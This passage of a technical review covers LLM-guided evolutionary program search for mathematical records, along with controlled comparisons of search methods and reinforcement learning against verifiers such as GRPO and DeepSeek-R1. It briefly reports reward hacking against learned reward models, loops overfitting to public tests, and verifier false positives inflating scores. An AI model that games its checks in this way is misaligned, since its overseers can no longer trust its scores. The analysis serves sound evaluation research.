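Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems, starting each time from a simple or random construction. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. These percentages apply to a hand-picked set of problems. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the problems on which it set records and advised on how to formulate them. The matches are also hard to interpret because many of the old records are probably already optimal.

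The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions, it is six, which is how many coins fit around another coin of the same size. In 11 dimensions, the best known arrangement had 592 spheres until AlphaEvolve found one with 593. To verify it, a computer has to check the distances between all 175,528 pairs of spheres. This proves that the kissing number in 11 dimensions is at least 593, but it doesn't determine whether 594 is possible.

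Some of the other gains were small. AlphaEvolve lowered the bound in an old Paul Erdős problem about overlapping sets from 0.380926 to 0.380924. Another problem is to find a constant that limits how flat the result can be when a function is convolved with itself. Earlier work had placed this constant between 1.28 and 1.50992. AlphaEvolve found a function that lowered the upper bound to 1.5053, a new record that closed only about 2% of the gap.

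**Matrix multiplication** drew the most attention. The textbook method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, compared with 64 for the textbook method. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for 4×4 matrices of complex numbers.

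Each method of this type corresponds to a way of writing a fixed three-dimensional table of numbers, called a tensor, as a sum of simple pieces, with one multiplication for each piece. The starting program searched for the pieces by gradient descent, a standard technique that makes small numerical corrections. AlphaEvolve rewrote this program and scored each version by the fewest pieces it reached and how often it reached that number from different random starts. The evaluator rounded every entry to the nearest whole or half number so that an approximate solution could not pass as an exact one. In one example, it took 15 rewrites to get from the original program to the improved one.

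Novikov and colleagues describe the result as the first improvement on Strassen in 56 years, which is true only with some qualifications. Strassen's 49 multiplications work over any field (a number system with the usual four operations), and AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, had already reduced the count to 47 for the field that contains only 0 and 1. Older methods for ordinary numbers also use fewer than 49 multiplications, but Novikov and colleagues explain in a footnote that these don't correspond to a tensor decomposition and can't be applied recursively to larger matrices.

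Recursion compounds the saving. A 1,024×1,024 matrix allows five levels of 4×4 blocks, and $(48/49)^5$ is about 0.90, so the new method needs about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. For a single 4×4 product, the older methods still need fewer multiplications.

For 14 matrix sizes, AlphaEvolve found ways to multiply two matrices using one to three fewer scalar multiplications than the previous record. For two 3×3 matrices, it matched the record of 23, and nobody knows whether that is the minimum.

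### Successes and failures on 67 problems

Georgiev and colleagues followed this up by testing AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, some solved and some open, and also reported the failures. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in most cases and improved on it in several.

On most of the problems where only the final object mattered, each time-limited search program started from the best construction found so far. Programs that search broadly tend to do well early, while programs that make fine adjustments do better near the end. Several different programs often contribute to the final object, and none of them could have found it alone.

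The team also used a harder setting, the "generalizer mode", which asks for one program that works for every size of a problem. One case was finite Kakeya sets. These are sets of points in a finite grid that contain a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to make them as small as possible. In three dimensions, for primes $p$ that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a general construction with

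$$\tfrac{1}{4}p^3 + \tfrac{7}{8}p^2 - \tfrac{1}{8}$$

points. For $p = 13$ this is 697 of the 2,197 points in the grid. The best earlier bound had the same first two terms, so the gain is confined to the small remainder.

In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve's construction was nearly the same as a published one. The team had not given it that paper, but the paper may have been in the language model's training data, so it is hard to tell whether AlphaEvolve rediscovered the construction or reproduced it. The four-dimensional proof was also too difficult for the system that had formalised the three-dimensional one, so the researchers had to check it by hand.

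AlphaEvolve sometimes did poorly where the score didn't improve smoothly as a construction got closer to the goal. Georgiev and colleagues also think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea. In their experience, it worked best for finding results "already within reach of current mathematics" that nobody had found because working out the right combination of standard ideas takes so long.

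### How much depended on the formulation

Mathematicians made several choices that decided whether these runs succeeded, including how to score each attempt. In one problem, the goal was to find how many identical cylinders can all touch each other. Scoring attempts by the distances between cylinders, rather than by the number touching, made the search faster and more successful. The distance score improves with every small movement in the right direction, while the number touching stays the same as the cylinders move closer together.

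Another example concerns Nikodym sets, which are related to Kakeya sets. For a two-dimensional grid over a field with $q$ elements, where $q$ is a perfect square, AlphaEvolve at first found sets that omitted only about $q \log q$ of the $q^2$ points. The researchers then added to the prompt that a set could omit about $q^{3/2}$ points, without saying how. For $q$ = 10,201, that is about 11 times as many. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that omitted a number of points proportional to $q^{3/2}$, and eventually reached the full amount. On an open problem, researchers can't give this hint with certainty, because nobody knows what is possible.

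In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve proposed a promising Nikodym set built from complicated surfaces. Mathematicians then replaced these with simpler surfaces and added a probabilistic argument, which gave a better result than either the old record or AlphaEvolve's version.

Georgiev and colleagues report that specialists in a problem always got much better results from AlphaEvolve than non-specialists. In the study described in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, 11 mathematicians set up more than 2,300 experiments with it in three months, and several of them published papers on what they found. Google DeepMind's experts had learned, for instance, to ask for a time-limited search for a kissing arrangement rather than for the arrangement itself, and to update the starting points together with the search program. A published record may thus be the last of many attempts at posing the problem, and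 the computing cost doesn't include the human work behind it.

### Combinatorial bounds in 2026

Ramsey numbers are a natural target for the same approach. The Ramsey number $R(s,t)$ is the smallest group size that guarantees either $s$ people who all know each other or $t$ people who are all strangers. A single group of $n$ people with neither proves that $R(s,t)$ is larger than $n$. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepMind researchers used AlphaEvolve in 2026 to improve the lower bounds for seven Ramsey numbers. An exact check can be slow, because 100 people contain about 17 trillion groups of ten, so a practical verifier needs a way to avoid going through them all.

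Bhan and colleagues worked on a version of the Zarankiewicz problem, which is to find the most 1s that fit in a grid of 0s and 1s if no three rows and three columns may cross in nine 1s (a forbidden block). They used OpenEvolve, an open-source program modelled on AlphaEvolve, and a scoring method adapted from the Ramsey work. Each candidate program returns two grids. The first scores only if it has no forbidden blocks, and gets points for its number of 1s plus a bonus for equalling or beating the best so far. The second may contain forbidden blocks, but scores higher the fewer it has relative to the number expected by chance. Only the first grid counts as a result, but scoring the second means the loop can make progress through near misses that a strict verifier would reject.

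For a grid of 11 rows and 21 columns, the loop placed 116 ones without creating any forbidden blocks. A random grid with that many ones would contain about 450 such blocks. Other mathematicians had already proved that 117 is impossible, so 116 is the maximum. Bhan and colleagues settled two more sizes in the same way, with 121 and 132 ones. All three results are known to be optimal only because others had proved matching upper bounds by other means.

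Bhan and colleagues also report lower bounds for 41 further sizes. As far as they know, nobody had published explicit lower bounds for these sizes before, so there are no earlier results to compare them with. The loop was also tested on seven sizes for which the exact number was already known. It reached that number for four and fell short for three, so some of the 41 new bounds are probably too low as well. They note, however, that the remaining gaps between lower and upper bounds may also come from upper bounds that are too high.

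### An agent in place of the single rewrite

In AlphaEvolve, the language model sees a prompt once and returns an edit. It can't try the edit first or find out why it was slow. In March 2026, NVIDIA presented AVO (short for "agentic variation operators"), which replaces this step with a complete coding agent, a language model that uses tools over many steps. Lecture notes from the University of Virginia write the difference as a change in the function that produces a new candidate from the population $P$:

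$$\text{Generate}(\text{Sample}(P)) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \text{Agent}(P, K, f).$$

Here $K$ is a collection of technical documentation and $f$ is the scoring function. Within one step, the agent can compare earlier programs, read the documentation, write code, run the test, check where the program loses time, and try again. The outer loop stores successful versions, and a supervising agent watches for stagnation.

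NVIDIA tried AVO on attention code for its own B200 chips. Over seven days without human help, the agent explored more than 500 ideas and kept 40 versions of the program. The best was up to 3.5% faster than NVIDIA's own library and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, another highly optimised program. At one point, measurements showed that one part of the program had run out of fast memory while another had some to spare, so the agent moved some across, which made one type of attention 2.1% faster. Adapting the finished program to a different variant of attention took another 30 minutes.

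An edit like that depends on a diagnosis, which is a good reason to expect agents to do better on code that experts have already tuned. But each step uses more computing and more calls to the verifier. The comparison with human-written programs doesn't show how far a loop of single rewrites would have got with the same time and budget.

### Failure rates, costs and the role of evolution

Researchers usually publish the best result of a search, so published discoveries reveal little about how often searches fail. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) describes a reproducibility crisis. It cites FunSearch's four successes in 140 runs and AlphaEvolve's dependence on private infrastructure, and calls on researchers to publish the distribution of their results and the verifier's code. The criticism is fair for claims about how well a system searches, but it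 doesn't affect the mathematical results, because anyone can recheck the 512 lists without FunSearch.

Discoveries also cost more when more runs fail. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) estimates that one FunSearch experiment of two million programs on admissible sets cost $800 to $1,400. All 15 runs on that problem improved the growth bound, so one run was enough. The cap set in dimension 8 took an average of 35 runs per success. If each run had cost the same, a success would have cost $28,000 to $49,000.

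Other searches were much cheaper. Bhan and colleagues paid about $15 to $30 for each grid size. Georgiev and colleagues beat the old record on the convolution problem for a few dollars by running a cheap model many times, but the same model could not find the most elaborate Nikodym sets. Georgiev and colleagues also found that running more searches in parallel gave faster results but needed more model calls in total.

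Both DeepMind teams tested whether evolution helped by comparing their system with a version that always gave the model the same starting program. FunSearch found one large admissible set in two of five runs, while the version without evolution found it in none of five. If the two were equally good, this split would occur by chance 22% of the time. FunSearch's average scores were also higher with evolution, and AlphaEvolve did better with evolution on both problems its developers tested, with three runs per version. These tests don't show how a conventional numerical search would have done, and Georgiev and colleagues concede that experts could probably have matched some of their improvements with traditional methods.

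## Controlled comparisons of search methods

A record-setting result from a discovery run doesn't show which part of the loop produced it. The gain could come from the evolutionary search, the language model, the way people posed the problem, or a large number of attempts. Researchers try to separate these causes by removing one part of a system and measuring how much worse it does (an ablation), or by comparing different search methods with the same models, prompt and budget.

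### Removing parts of AlphaEvolve

Novikov and colleagues ran ablations on two of their tasks. For matrix multiplication, they tested five reduced versions of AlphaEvolve:

- The model always saw the same starting program (the test of evolution mentioned earlier).
- The prompt contained no background on the problem.
- The system could not revise its own prompt instructions.
- The model could rewrite only the loss function (the error that the numerical search tries to reduce), with the rest of the program fixed.
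- One small language model replaced the mix of small and large ones.

For kissing numbers, the team tested only the first two. They compared versions at equal shares of the computing budget and reported that every part made a significant difference. However, they published only curves of a combined score, so it's hard to say how many multiplications any one part saved or how many spheres it added.

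Ablations also tend to favour the complete system, because developers usually tune settings with all the parts in place. A version with one part missing may therefore do worse than a system designed to be simple.

### Two simple baselines

Gideoni and colleagues built two such systems as baselines and compared them with ShinkaEvolve on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. The first is independent sampling, the memoryless loop used in the earlier calculations. Here it keeps the best program it finds.

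The second method, called sequential conditioned sampling, starts with 20 independent programs. Each prompt for the next 20 also contains three programs from the previous batch, with their scores. The method picks these three at random from those that ran successfully, so a high score doesn't make a program more likely to be shown to the model. After ten batches, the method starts over.

Each method had a $20 budget for language models from the Gemini 2.5 family, which paid for 500 to 800 rounds of ShinkaEvolve. The team adjusted ShinkaEvolve's settings because the defaults were not competitive with the baselines.

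| Problem (better direction) | Record before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.5098 | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower) | 0.3809 | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
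| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1446 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Distance ratio for 16 points (lower) | 12.890 | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles, 11 points (higher) | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions (higher) | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing, 26 circles (higher) | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

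Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two of the nine problems, tied on two and lost on five. The sequential method beat ShinkaEvolve on four, tied on two and lost on three. Both baselines were faster, taking one to three hours per problem compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because they can run many programs at once.

Rough parity is a fair reading of the results, but ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem because of the cost, and another run could have changed several of them. The $20 budget also matters, because on four of the nine problems none of the searches reached even the record that stood before AlphaEvolve. On the kissing number, they fell short of that record by more than 150 spheres. AlphaEvolve's own results can't be compared fairly with the others, since its budget was unknown but probably much larger and its prompts contained more expert knowledge.

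The team found a similar pattern on ten optimisation problems from AtCoder, a Japanese programming-contest site. With 50 programs per problem, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten. The team also compared the baselines with AIDE, a code-evolution system built for machine-learning competitions, on ten Kaggle competitions, with 24 hours and one graphics processor for each. The sequential method did better than AIDE on six, and independent sampling did better on only two. Programs for these competitions almost never ran at the first attempt, so the team had to let both baselines repair errors until a program worked, which gave even the "independent" baseline a small test-and-refine loop.

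Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) report contrary evidence in *CODEEVOLVE*. Their system combines islands, an archive of varied programs, evolving prompts, and repeated refinement of good programs. With the same model and budget as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, it found the best solution on six of nine problem instances, which they credit to the parts working together. If so, the design of an evolutionary system does matter. But both of the systems it was compared with were also evolutionary, so the comparison doesn't show how well plain sampling would have done on the same budget.

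### Changing the search space

All four methods in the table reached 0.3521 on the uncertainty inequality because of how the problem was formulated. The problem concerns a function $f$ and its Fourier transform $\hat f$, which describes $f$ as a mixture of waves. Let $A(f)$ be the smallest radius beyond which $f$ is never negative. For symmetric functions with $f(0) \le 0$ and $\hat f(0) \le 0$, the product $A(f)A(\hat f)$ cannot fall below some constant $C$. The product for any valid function is an upper bound on $C$, so the goal is to find a function that makes it small.

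The AlphaEvolve team took their formulation from an earlier mathematical paper. It allows only functions of the form

$$f(x) = e^{-\pi x^2}\sum_{n=0}^{3}\alpha_n H_{4n}\!\left(\sqrt{2\pi}\,x\right), \qquad f(0)=0,$$

where the $H_{4n}$ are fixed polynomials (Hermite polynomials) and the search chooses the coefficients $\alpha_n$. Each of these functions equals its own Fourier transform, so the second condition holds automatically. That leaves about three numbers to choose, and every method probably found the best function of this form. No search algorithm can do better than the best candidate in its search space.

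Gideoni and colleagues then extended the sum to $n = 7$. They also rescaled the polynomials, because the leading coefficient of $H_{28}$ is $2^{28}$, about 268 million, which is large enough to cause rounding problems. The new family contains all the old functions (with the extra coefficients set to zero), so its best member can't be worse. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all reached 0.3482. This gain of 0.0039 is roughly twenty times AlphaEvolve's gain over the previous record, and it came from people changing the problem the loop was solving.

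Shrinking the search space had the opposite effect. When the team limited the Erdős overlap problem to functions with ten steps, all three methods got stuck at 0.3824. When it capped the radii in circle packing at 0.1, all three again reached the same sum, which the paper gives as 2.514. This is probably a misprint for 2.541, since the simple grid with one small circle in a gap already reaches 2.5414.

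These tests show that better searching brings no further gain once several methods have reached the best result a formulation allows. But on the kissing number, every method stopped far below the known record, so the search itself could still improve.

### Hints in the prompt

A prompt can also contain part of the answer. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing gives the best known sum of the radii, suggests placing larger circles near the centre and smaller ones near the edges, and names a software library for optimising the radii. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times with this prompt and three times with one that only stated the problem. It found the best packing in all three runs with the hints and in one of three without them. With so few runs, a split this favourable to the hints would occur 20% of the time even if they made no difference.

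The same hints made both baselines worse. Independent sampling's score fell from 2.632 to 2.626, and the sequential method's fell from 2.63590 to 2.621. The team suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the prompt to prevent the errors that their own system tends to make. In an earlier version of the study, the team instead gave independent sampling a function that computes the best radii for given centres, and it found ShinkaEvolve's best packing with 1,000 samples.

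A fair comparison therefore requires giving every method the same prompt. Even then, a prompt tuned to one method can bias the result, so the main comparison used plain prompts.

### Which edits raise the score

Final scores don't show what happens during a run. Pelleriti and colleagues examined 121 runs of four evolutionary systems (OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve) on six mathematical tasks and ten AtCoder problems. The runs used five language models and produced 10,672 different programs. A language model sorted the edits into nine kinds, often giving one edit several labels. The kinds were tuning numerical settings, refining an existing routine, replacing a core part of the algorithm, adding a component, making code faster, fixing bugs, removing code, reorganising it, and adding or dropping a software library.

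Changes to numerical settings were the most common, but other edits were more likely to help. The odds of a higher score were 1.55 times as high for edits that replaced a core part of the algorithm as for edits that didn't, and 1.61 times as high for edits that made the code faster. For changes of software library, the ratio was 3.58, but this figure is less reliable because it is based on 104 edits and the labelling model agreed poorly with a human on this category. These ratios are correlations, so prompting a loop to make more rewrites might not improve it.

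About 30% of all added lines of code restored lines that the same lineage had deleted, typically five rounds earlier. The share of restored lines rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs. Some of this restoration may be harmless, since two quite different programs can share a line, but a loop that often restores deleted code is probably retesting some old ideas.

To find out how much of the progress came only from tuning constants, the team took 36 programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems. A language model picked out the constants worth adjusting in each program, usually about six. Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that uses the scores so far to choose which settings to test next, then tried 24 settings for each program. The rest of the code stayed the same.

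Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs. In 15 cases, the team also compared the tuned program with the final winner of its evolutionary run, and the tuned program matched or beat the winner in 13. The most extreme case was a Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible. Evolution had reached a score of 0.521 after 100 rounds, while tuning a program from the middle of that run gave 0.886.

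A numerical method that needs little compute could often have replaced the later rounds of a mathematical run, but not the earlier rounds, because the team tuned programs that the search had already written. A sensible loop would have the language model change a program's structure and a numerical optimiser set its constants.

Luck also affects which program wins, even when a good prompt makes decent results repeatable. The team took 36 prompts that had produced a new best program and ran each one ten more times. The new programs nearly always worked, but almost none were identical to the original, and they typically reached 76% of its score.

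### Public and private tests

On the AtCoder problems, the loop selects programs by their scores on public tests, while the contest's official ranking uses private ones. Pelleriti and colleagues took the successive best programs from 30 combinations of run and problem and rescored them on the private tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning that their public scores improved without a matching improvement in their private scores.

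On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 even though its public score rose. There are too few runs to prove that one system overfits more than the other, but the result weakens conclusions drawn from public scores. These include the baselines' eight wins out of ten on AtCoder problems, which Gideoni and colleagues measured on the public tests. The mathematical results are more reliable because the checker directly tests the object the researchers want.

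### Many runs or long runs

A fixed budget can allow one long run or many short ones. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, measured how much this choice matters. They tested OpenEvolve, EvoX (which changes its own selection rule during a run) and AdaEvolve (an adaptive method) on five tasks, using the language model GPT-5 mini. They ran each method 40 independent times on each task, with 200 rounds per run. Two tasks were mathematical: circle packing and Heilbronn triangles. The other three were scheduling work on servers that run language models (PRISM), planning cheap data transfers (Cloudcast) and scheduling database transactions.

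With this record, they could calculate what any smaller budget would have achieved without running anything again. To find the expected best score of $k$ runs after $t$ rounds, they take each run's best score up to round $t$ and average the top score over all possible groups of $k$ runs. If $v_1 \le \dots \le v_{40}$ are the sorted scores, the result is

$$\sum_{j=k}^{40} v_j\,\frac{\binom{j-1}{k-1}}{\binom{40}{k}},$$

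because $\binom{j-1}{k-1}$ of the $\binom{40}{k}$ groups have $v_j$ as their best score. A result that only one of the 40 runs reached appears in a quarter of all groups of ten, for example.

The table gives the expected best scores after 200 rounds, with the leader in bold. It leaves out transaction scheduling, where a faulty verifier inflated some scores.

| Task | Runs | EvoX | OpenEvolve | AdaEvolve |
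|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudcast (× 0.001) | 1 | 1.19 | 1.33 | **1.50** |
| | 40 | **1.82** | 1.52 | 1.59 |
| Heilbronn triangles (× 0.01) | 1 | 2.955 | 2.931 | **3.039** |
| | 40 | **3.523** | 3.388 | 3.498 |
| PRISM | 1 | 26.254 | 26.240 | **26.285** |
| | 40 | 26.256 | 26.256 | **26.788** |
| Circle packing | 1 | **2.6141** | 2.5472 | 2.6137 |
| | 40 | **2.6360** | 2.6234 | 2.6358 |

On Cloudcast, EvoX ranks last with one run and first with 40. The leader also changes on Heilbronn triangles, but not on PRISM or circle packing. A method with poor average results can still win over many runs if its results vary a lot, because only the best result counts. A comparison based on one run per method can therefore point to the wrong method for someone who plans to do 40.

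The best way to divide a budget also varied. With a budget of 800 candidates on PRISM, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 rounds, and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22 rounds. EvoX's best PRISM score overall came from 32 runs of 60 rounds, so running longer than 60 rounds did not improve the score. Oved and colleagues see no way yet to predict the best split without first testing different combinations of run count and length.

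The rankings at 40 runs are less certain than they look because they rest on a single sample of 40. One lucky run can decide the order, and another 40 runs might produce a different one. The evidence that a single run is unreliable is stronger than the evidence that any particular method is best.

### Scores and written feedback

A loop can give the language model only a score, or it can explain where a candidate solution failed. Detailed feedback should help because the model can then target a known fault. Testing this properly requires changing only the feedback, which few comparisons do.

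GEPA has a model write down lessons from earlier attempts to guide the next change, whereas a plain evolutionary loop shows the model earlier programs and their scores. Its developers' paper, subtitled *Reflective Prompt Evolution Can Outperform Reinforcement Learning*, compares it with reinforcement learning. This comparison can help someone choose between the two methods, but it doesn't isolate the effect of written feedback. Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights in response to a numerical reward, while GEPA edits text and leaves the weights alone. An advantage could therefore come from the kind of feedback or from editing text instead of weights.

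Comparing GEPA with other evolutionary systems doesn't isolate the effect of feedback either, because their selection rules differ too. In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues recorded, GEPA rejected 1,708 of 2,137 programs, while the logs of the other three systems contain no rejections.

*The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) comes closer to a clean test. An agent based on the language model GLM-4.7 wrote programs that find the short DNA patterns to which particular proteins bind. The score is the chance that a program ranks a DNA sequence with real binding sites above one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the full version of the loop, the agent had to follow a simplified scientific method by stating a hypothesis, predicting the score, and explaining any difference between the prediction and the result. Other versions left out parts of this procedure or replaced the detailed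 results for each protein with one overall score. Smith ran each version ten times and compared the runs after 15 scored rounds.

| | Detailed results | One overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Full scientific procedure | 0.794 | 0.832 |
| No procedure | 0.846 | 0.811 |

Versions that received detailed feedback did better than those that didn't when the procedure was absent, but worse when it was used. Both differences are below 0.04, and Smith estimates that ten runs per version can reliably detect only differences of at least 0.063. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether detailed feedback helps.

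While developing the system, Smith saw much faster progress after fixing an error that had been deleting detailed feedback, and he called this feedback perhaps the most important single factor. But he had also switched to a better benchmark and rewritten the prompt around the same time, so the improvement could have had other causes.

The comparison with independent sampling was clearer. Smith collected about 200 programs from single attempts and calculated that the best of 15 would score about 0.846 on average. Seven of the ten loop versions failed to beat 15 independent attempts that used the prompt from the version without the procedure. The full procedure did clearly worse than independent sampling and used seven to eight times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). However, each single attempt was an agent session of about a million tokens, which is far more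 work than one reply from a model.

One loop did win on this benchmark, with a score of 0.890. It gave the agent only the problem, the scoring interface, the starting program and its last attempt. The advantage disappeared on a held-out test with 53 proteins, where the loop's best program scored 0.874 and the best independent one scored 0.876. Smith concludes that automated research of this kind amounts to sampling, selecting and remixing what the model already knows. The experiment covered only one model, one task and 15 rounds, which is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion.

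### When iteration helps

These results conflict less than they seem to. In the ablations by Novikov and colleagues, the version without evolution neither showed the model earlier programs nor selected among them by score. The sequential baseline still shows the model earlier programs but doesn't select among them by score. It beat independent sampling on four of the nine mathematical problems, tied on three and lost on two, and did better on seven of the ten Kaggle competitions. Much of the benefit of iteration may therefore come from showing the model programs that work, and elaborate rules for choosing them may add little at small budgets.

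Independent sampling is hard to beat when the model has a fair chance of writing a complete, near-optimal program in one attempt. All methods tied on the uncertainty inequality and on the distance ratio for 16 points, where good optimisation code is apparently enough. Iteration helps more when first drafts usually fail and the test shows what to repair, as in the Kaggle competitions, or when a solution needs several improvements that each raise the score.

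The kissing number looks like a problem of the second kind. Gideoni and colleagues expected iterative methods to do better on it, because models tend to write out an arrangement directly without building on known ones. Yet their two baselines tied at 438. AlphaEvolve reached 593, but it also had more expert knowledge and probably a much larger budget, so we can't attribute its higher score to evolution alone.

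Most of these experiments were small. Runs lasted 15 rounds in Smith's study, 100 in Pelleriti and colleagues' and 200 in Oved and colleagues', while FunSearch sampled on the order of a million programs. Small budgets may favour simple methods, because a population needs time to grow before selection has much effect. In Pelleriti and colleagues' mathematical runs, the best program typically appeared about three quarters of the way through, so running past 100 rounds might have brought further gains. However, Gideoni and colleagues cite work by Tsoukalas and colleagues on formal proofs, in which a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment.

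None of the studies used the strongest models available by late 2026, and stronger models could favor either independent sampling or iterative refinement. A stronger model is more likely to write the whole solution at once, which helps independent sampling most. It may also make better use of error messages and earlier programs, which would help refinement. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve improves with better language models, whereas FunSearch got no benefit from larger ones.

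A fair test at AlphaEvolve's scale would be expensive. The grid by Oved and colleagues took up to 120,000 candidates across three methods and five tasks, even with a small model. Repeating it with a frontier model and tests that run for hours would take a similar number of candidates, each costing much more.

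## Training a model against a verifier

The searches compared so far make more tries at a fixed success rate $p$. Training against a verifier is meant to raise $p$, both on the training problems and on others.

### Fine-tuning on accepted answers

The simplest method is rejection sampling followed by fine-tuning. The model writes several answers to each training question, the verifier rejects the wrong ones, and the developer adjusts the model's weights to make the remaining answers more likely. The developer can then repeat the cycle with the improved model.

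Easy questions tend to dominate this kind of training. With eight answers per question, a question the model gets right 90% of the time yields about seven accepted answers on average, while one it gets right 5% of the time yields 0.4. Unless the developer limits the number of accepted answers per question, most of the training repeats what the model already does well. The method also ignores the failed answers, although they show what to avoid.

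### Group relative policy optimization

RLVR can use the failures as well. A widely used algorithm for it is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with other answers to the same question. The model writes a group of $G$ answers, the verifier gives each a reward $r_i$ (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), and the algorithm computes an *advantage* for each answer:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

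Suppose two of eight answers pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each passing answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each failing answer has −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

Training then changes the weights slightly, making answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule stops the update from changing an answer's probability further once it has changed by a set factor, and an optional penalty keeps the model close to an earlier version. The advantage applies to the whole answer, so if a correct solution contains unnecessary steps, training makes those steps more likely too.

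| Passing answers out of 8 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight answers pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is zero too, so in practice the software adds a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The group has used computing time and taught the model nothing. The chance that a group contains both passes and fails is

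$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

If a model has probability $p$ of answering a question correctly, the chance that eight answers include both correct and incorrect ones is 99% when $p$ is 50%, but only 8% when $p$ is 1% or 99%. With RLVR, the model therefore learns mostly from questions it currently finds moderately difficult, and learns nothing from questions it never solves.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, describes two common modifications to GRPO. DAPO filters out groups whose rewards are all equal. Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never solves. Without that division, the advantages in the example would be 0.75 and −0.25. Neither change protects against a bad verifier, since GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

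### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1*, a paper that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025, made this kind of training widely known. DeepSeek first trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone, starting from a base model that had learned only to continue text. For mathematics, the verifier compared the final answer with an answer key. For programming contest problems, it compiled the program and ran it on test cases. A second, equally weighted reward checked whether the model kept its reasoning separate from its answer. DeepSeek used no learned reward models for these tasks because it had found that long training against such models leads to reward hacking.

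Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one answer per problem, and a majority vote over 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The verifier did not score the reasoning, yet answers grew much longer during training and increasingly contained checks and new attempts. Accuracy jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length, so some of the gain depended on allowing more computation per answer.

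DeepSeek-R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the company first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples and then applied reinforcement learning. It next used rejection sampling to build a new fine-tuning set. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) puts this set at about 800,000 examples, including some unrelated to reasoning. The last step was another round of reinforcement learning. The final model scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, hardly more than DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

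Progress was slower in software engineering, where DeepSeek reports no huge improvement over its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. It says the tests took so long to run that it had not applied large-scale reinforcement learning to such tasks. This fits the claim that fast checking speeds up improvement, but it is the developer's explanation and not a controlled comparison.

The scores are now mostly of historical interest, but the method has spread. According to Gupta and Joshi, RLVR is the basis of most open reasoning models in 2026, and developers are extending it to medicine, science and open-ended writing. The verifiers in these fields are often language models that grade answers against a list of criteria.

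### AlphaProof and formal proofs

Developers can also train a model against a proof checker. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system trained against one called Lean. Its network, which at three billion parameters is small for a language model, takes the current state of a proof, proposes commands that might advance it, and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A tree search tries out the commands in Lean. Each command subtracts one point, so shorter proofs score higher.

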